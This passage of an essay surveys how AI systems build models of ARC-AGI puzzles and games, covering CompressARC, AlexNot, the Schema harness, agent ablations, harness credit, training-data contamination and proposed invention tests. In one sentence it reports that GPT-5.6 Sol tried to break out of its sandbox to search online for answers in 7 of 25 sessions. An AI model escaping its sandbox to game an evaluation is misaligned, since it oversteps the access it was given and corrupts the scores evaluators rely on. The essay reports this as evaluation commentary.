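The network takes in random numbers and gives a probability for the colour of every cell in every grid, including the blank grid where the answer should go. The code length is the number of bits needed to specify the random numbers plus the number needed to correct the network's guesses about the known cells. Training adjusts the network to lower this total over 2,000 steps, which take about 20 minutes. The program then uses the colours the network has put in the blank grid as its answer, without checking them. Liao and Gu hope that the shortest description of the known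 grids will also fill in the unknown one sensibly, as "a small shape in the colour of the dots" does in the example.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. An ordinary network trained on the same single puzzle solved 0.75%, so minimising code length achieved something that plain fitting didn't. This is about the cleanest experimental evidence for the compression view. But the code length omits the network's own weights, which take up 1.2 million bits at two bytes each, while writing out even a large puzzle cell by cell takes about 30,000 bits. The weights take up the same space whatever their values, so omitting them doesn't change which description is shortest, but it does mean that CompressARC isn't compressing in the sense the Hutter Prize requires. Liao and Gu also designed the network by hand so that swapping colours or rotating a puzzle makes no difference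 to it, which built in a good part of the knowledge needed to solve the puzzles. CompressARC scores about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program that evolves other programs and keeps those that best compress a puzzle's examples. It uses hand-written pattern-matchers, not a neural network, to suggest where to search. The results are short programs that a person can read. AlexNot solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, nearly 6,000 times cheaper than the 2025 contest winner, though the winner was tested on hidden puzzles. Combined with the winner, it reached 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard. Another version recovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements. BACON did similar work earlier with much more convenient data.

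*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that makes a language model work like a physicist when it plays games. The model decides which parts of the screen are objects and which properties matter, then writes a program for how they change with each action. It tests the program against the record of play and uses it to plan its moves. BACON's critics said no one should separate choosing what to describe from finding the rules, and in Schema the same model does both and can revise either.

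Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are slightly inflated, because any game that scored below 80 got a second run with a stronger model or setting, and the higher score counted.

| System | How it builds a model | Tested on | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Compresses the single puzzle it is solving | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | 20% | About 20 minutes a puzzle |
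| AlexNot | Evolves short programs | ARC-AGI-2, public evaluation | 13.3% | $0.000035 a puzzle |
| Schema with Claude | Writes the game's rules as a program and tests it | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 98.98% | – |
| baseline1 | Writes and checks a simulator, then plans in it | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 99.0% | $400 |
| DreamTeam | Six agents share one simulator | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 38.1% | $18,000 |

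The last two rows come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where entrants report their own scores. Other small systems also learn from the puzzles themselves. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles alone in an hour and a half, with the test answers hidden.

Rodionov (2026), who also created baseline1, tested whether a model needs to be required to build a simulator. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* compares four versions of an agent on the public games. The first kept its ideas about a game as text. The second had to write them as a runnable program. The third also had to keep simplifying that program by replacing special cases with shared rules, and the fourth had to do all of this and make the program reproduce every recorded screen exactly. All four could write code at any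 time.

The strictest version always performed best, though sometimes narrowly, and used far more resources. Otherwise the differences were smaller than Rodionov expected, and switching to a stronger model often mattered more. With GPT-5.5, the agent that kept notes in text beat the one that had to write a program. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the text version finished every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The simplification prompts, a rough stand-in for a preference for short descriptions, helped in three of four settings.

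### Who did the building

A sceptic can credit the harness rather than the model, and some harnesses do contain a great deal of human understanding. The ARC Prize Foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Another, the Duke harness, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on a different game. A harness that works on only some games probably contains its designers' ideas about those games, so the Foundation excludes such harnesses from its official scores.

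The objection doesn't work against Astra's 99.9%, because the adapter that raised its score contained nothing about the games and only preserved Astra's own reasoning. If a person's memory counts as part of the person, it seems harsh to count the preserved reasoning against Astra. An experiment by the developer Jeremy Berman supports the same conclusion. According to the Chinese news report *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (凤凰网, 2026), he gave Claude Opus 5 a computer with no internet access, a command for making moves and a log of what had happened. Although he didn't ask for any modelling, Opus 5 wrote 269 programs, including search functions for 23 of the 25 public games and working simulators for nine. It scored 96.2% at a cost of $540.

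That score isn't comparable with Opus 5's official 30.2%, because the official test uses the harder hidden games. Models also don't always try to solve a game by building a model of it. Berman gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same setup, and in 7 of 25 sessions it tried to break out of the sandbox and look for answers online.

It is harder to rule out that a system learned its model of a puzzle in training instead of building it on the spot. While solving an ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to the colours by name, although its instructions gave them only as numbers and never mentioned ARC. The ARC Prize Foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC puzzles were in its training data. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a system on the solved ones, leaving it little to work out when it meets a new one. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a developer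 had done the same with games.

Models that did very well on the static puzzles often did very badly on the games. GPT-5.6 Sol got 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. As late as November, according to ARC Prize, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small got 81.7% and 2.6%. A general ability to work out rules on the spot should carry over better than that, so the scores are some reason to doubt that the models have one, though OpenAI's experiment suggests that the standard harness explains part of the gap.

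Practicing on invented games still doesn't give a model the answers to the hidden ones. The hidden games overlap little with the public ones, and each has its own rules, so the skills that could carry over are mostly exploring and testing guesses. Chollet counts learning strategies as part of intelligence when evolution supplies them, so it would be odd to hold them against a model that got them from practice. People who have played a lot of video games also do better at new ones, and we still credit them with working out the new game.

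The contest results ease the worry about leaks, because entries run offline on games the Foundation guards closely. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard using one graphics chip for nine hours. It runs an open model, and its agents write confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts into files. The system doesn't train its weights on the test games. Everything it learns about a game is in its input or in those files, so it is a very clear case of in-context learning.

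The remaining objection is that the puzzles never needed intelligence, as *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued about ARC-AGI-1. According to the paper, each puzzle has a single right answer, given by the simplest rule that fits, so a program can find it from the grids it has without exploring. This was a good objection, since a brute-force search through hand-written rules once solved 40% of the hidden puzzles, and the designers of ARC-AGI-2 removed every puzzle that such a search could solve.

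ARC-AGI-3 answers the objection more fully, because most of the task is exploration. Its designers also tested the games with a million random moves and required that these beat no level after the first. Part of the objection remains, because the games are small worlds with exact rules, a grid, turns, and an immediate response to every action, which suits a system that is good at writing programs. The results don't show that a model could build an equally good account of an office or a disease.

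But that argument is about the range of tasks for which AI systems can build models. The original claim was that they only retrieve what they learned in training, and I don't think it holds for the strongest systems on this kind of task. If a system has never seen a game, but writes down its rules, checks them and wins in fewer moves than most people, it has built a model of the game, whatever its training contributed.

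The Foundation's April paper credits reasoning models with some fluid intelligence, so Chollet's own position has moved part of the way. The paper also says that human reasoning, unlike the models', isn't tied to knowledge of a domain. That seems too strong, since people who know no chemistry reason badly about chemistry. When OpenAI complained about the standard harness, Chollet agreed that general-purpose settings are fair if their developers didn't make them for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he also asked companies to report the settings and the cost. By that standard, Astra's 99.9% looks legitimate. The Foundation had said that a system would beat the test by matching human efficiency across all the private games. Astra has matched it on the half used for testing companies' models.

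### Inventing something

The Foundation always expected to replace its tests, because it wants to measure whatever gap remains between people and machines. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 should arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that can't be done without a new idea. The April paper said that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were still well out of reach.

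It isn't obvious how to score invention. A game's rules already exist, so a player's model is good if it matches them. Kepler had no known rules to check his law against, and the people who judged it needed decades to see why it mattered.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a test that avoids this problem by using history. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein finished in 1915. The date suits the test because the ingredients were available but the last step was very hard. Physicists had special relativity and the mathematics of curved space, and they knew that Mercury's orbit drifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had calculated that the Sun should bend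 starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. The finished theory gives about 1.75. To check the system's theory, researchers would only need to see whether it gets Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight right.

The test would be hard to run properly. Old books come with modern introductions, and libraries misdate their scans, so later physics could leak into the training text. Asking for a theory in which gravity is the curvature of spacetime would also give away most of the answer, much as BACON's programmers did when they picked the columns of data.

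Finding enough old text to train on is also a problem. The trials so far have used small models, such as Ranke-4B, a family built by historical researchers that includes a version whose training text stops at 1913. Its makers trained it on about 80 billion tokens, a twenty-fifth of what Llama 2 had, to study how people of the time saw the world, not to do physics. If a model like that can't find general relativity, we learn very little, since almost no physicist alive in 1911 could either. A success would tell us more, because the model couldn't have retrieved the theory from its training text.
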